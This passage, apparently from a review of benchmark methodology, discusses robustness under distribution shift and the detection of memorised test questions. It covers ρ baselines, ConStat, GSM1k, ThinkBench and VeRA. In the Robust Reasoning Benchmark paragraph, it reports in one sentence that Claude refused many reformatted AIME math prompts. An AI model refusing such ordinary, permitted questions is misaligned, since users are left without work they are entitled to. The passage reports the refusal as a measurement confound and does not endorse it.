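Their accuracy table shows a similar problem between models. These are the accuracies, in percent, of the largest model in each family after training on 128 SNLI examples. Guessing gives 50% on every set.

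| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ID) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail (school science) | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS (built to expose word-overlap shortcuts) | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI (written to fool earlier models) | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| WNLI | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 49.7 | 69.6 |

OPT leads OLMo2 by 16 points on SciTail, but OLMo2 leads by 20 on PAWS. Given the two models' SNLI accuracies, any rising logit baseline with a slope of at most 1 predicts that OLMo2 will lead by no more than 17 points. OPT therefore has the higher ρ on SciTail, and OLMo2 has the higher ρ on PAWS. A paper that used only one of these sets could find either model more robust, depending on which set it used.

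The partial correlations are harder to interpret. Each residual is a ρ whose baseline comes from the model's own checkpoints, so the correlations show whether robustness to two shifts rises and falls together during training, but not whether models that are robust to one shift tend to be robust to another. Noise may also hide a pattern, because OPT was close to chance on PAWS, WNLI and ANLI, where small residuals mean little. The checkpoints come from three runs, so they are far from independent. The experiments cover only inference tasks, and the team could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test data in pre-training.

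A single ρ is weak evidence that a language model is robust in general. Reporting ρ for each OOD set, along with the ID score and the chance level, is safer than picking one set or giving only an average.

### Signs of memorised test questions

A model that has memorised part of an old benchmark scores higher on it than its ability on new questions would suggest. Suppose a model can solve 70% of new, similar questions and has also memorised the answers to a random quarter of the old ones. It then scores 77.5% on the old benchmark. If uncontaminated models score the same on the old and new questions, this model's ρ on the new questions is 70 − 77.5 = −7.5 points.

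In an early example, Miller and colleagues plotted SQuAD models' scores on the public development set against scores on the hidden test set. Nearly all the models lay close to a line with a slope of 0.97. The three exceptions had been trained directly on the development set.

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) turns this idea into a statistical test. It swaps the axes, so a contaminated model lies above the curve.

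1. Score 20 reference models and a random guesser on the original benchmark and on a similar new one.
2. Sort each list of scores separately, pair the scores that have the same rank, and fit a smooth curve H to the pairs.
3. For the model under test, compute δ = (original score) − H(new score).
4. Resample the models and the questions to find out how easily chance could produce such a δ.

In one illustration, a model scores 60% on the new benchmark, which corresponds to an expected score of 37% on the original. It actually scores 72% on the original, so δ, the difference between the actual and expected scores, is 35 points.

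To check the method, Dekoninck and colleagues trained models on half of a benchmark's questions. The test flagged 98% of the 61 usable models, and its estimates closely matched the measured advantage on those questions (r² of 0.94). Among public models, it gave a δ of 8.3 points for Mistral-7b-v0.1 on GSM8k, a set of grade-school math problems, and 6.6 points for Llama-3-70b on science questions.

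A large δ need not mean memorisation, though. Microsoft's small Phi-2 model had a δ of 36.4 on GSM8k when the comparison set was MathQA. The team thinks δ was large because GSM8k lets a model write out its working, whereas MathQA requires an immediate multiple-choice answer. Pairing scores by rank also produces a rising curve even when the models rank differently on the two benchmarks. And if the reference models are contaminated too, δ measures only the contamination beyond theirs.

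*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) adapted models with reinforcement learning on one half of a benchmark and tested them on both halves. It also fitted a line, in this case to the models' accuracies on the two halves. The line was only slightly below the diagonal, so the adaptation had hardly overfitted to the questions it used. Since both halves come from the same benchmark, this is not a test of distribution shift.

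### Studies that report only a drop

Most of the recent work on fresh copies of benchmarks compares old and new scores directly, without a fitted baseline. This is reasonable only if the new questions are as hard as the old ones.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) compared models' scores on GSM8k with their scores on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems commissioned in the same style. The paper made a strong case that the two sets are similarly difficult. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8k problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k, while the leading ones scored about the same on both. Models with larger drops also tended to assign higher probability to GSM8k's text (Spearman r² of 0.36), which suggests partial memorisation. Phi-2 dropped by 6 points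 but still solved more than half of the new problems. ConStat did not flag Phi-2 when it used newly generated GSM8k-style questions for comparison, so the two approaches can disagree about the same model.

In *ThinkBench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025) rewrote questions from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. Across 16 models, scores fell by an average of 24.9% on contests from 1983 to 2023 and 11.8% on the 2024 contest. They attribute the larger drop on older contests to leaked questions. Part of the drop comes from the scoring. Each question has one version with a new story and three with typos or irrelevant text, and the out-of-distribution score averages the result on the new story with the worst of the other three results. A model with an independent 50% chance of solving each version would score 31%, even if it had memorised nothing. The 2024 figure also comes from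 only 30 questions.

They did not fit a line to their results, but their table contains the data to do so. On logit axes, a line fitted to the 16 pairs of scores for the older contests has a slope of about 0.96. OpenAI's o1-preview and the open model s1.1-32B score 74.2% and 75.2% on the original questions, and lose 8 and 18 points respectively. Their ρ values are about +5 and −5, but both are only slightly more than one residual standard deviation from the line, so s1.1-32B's 18-point drop is weak evidence of memorisation. Mixtral has the largest relative drop, 50%, but its score fell only from 1.2% to 0.6%.

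*VeRA* (2026) tested 16 models on new versions of old problems that keep the same computation but change the inputs. Scores fell by 12.8 points on AIME 2024 and 6.9 on AIME 2025 when one model wrote the new versions, and by 15.1 and 6.3 when another did. The larger drops on the older contest are consistent with memorisation, and comparing the two years is more informative than either drop alone.

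Accuracy can drop under distribution shift for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 changes of text format to AIME problems. Open-weight models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average, while most frontier models lost little. Claude was an exception because it refused to answer many of the altered prompts, so its drop is weak evidence about its mathematical ability.

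Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested whether memorisation explains why language models are more robust on MNLI than on ANLI. With nouns removed, the seven models that answered directly kept 36–70% of their above-chance performance on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. Three indicators of exposure during pre-training had no link with robustness, even though MNLI is old and widely copied. The team then wrote 368 new items, some in MNLI's style and some without its telltale cues, such as negation in contradictions. All eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items, although none could have seen them. Removing the function words that carry such cues, rather than the nouns, reversed the advantage. An unusually good score on an old benchmark can therefore come from shortcuts in how people wrote its questions, and a new version written in the same way would not reveal them.
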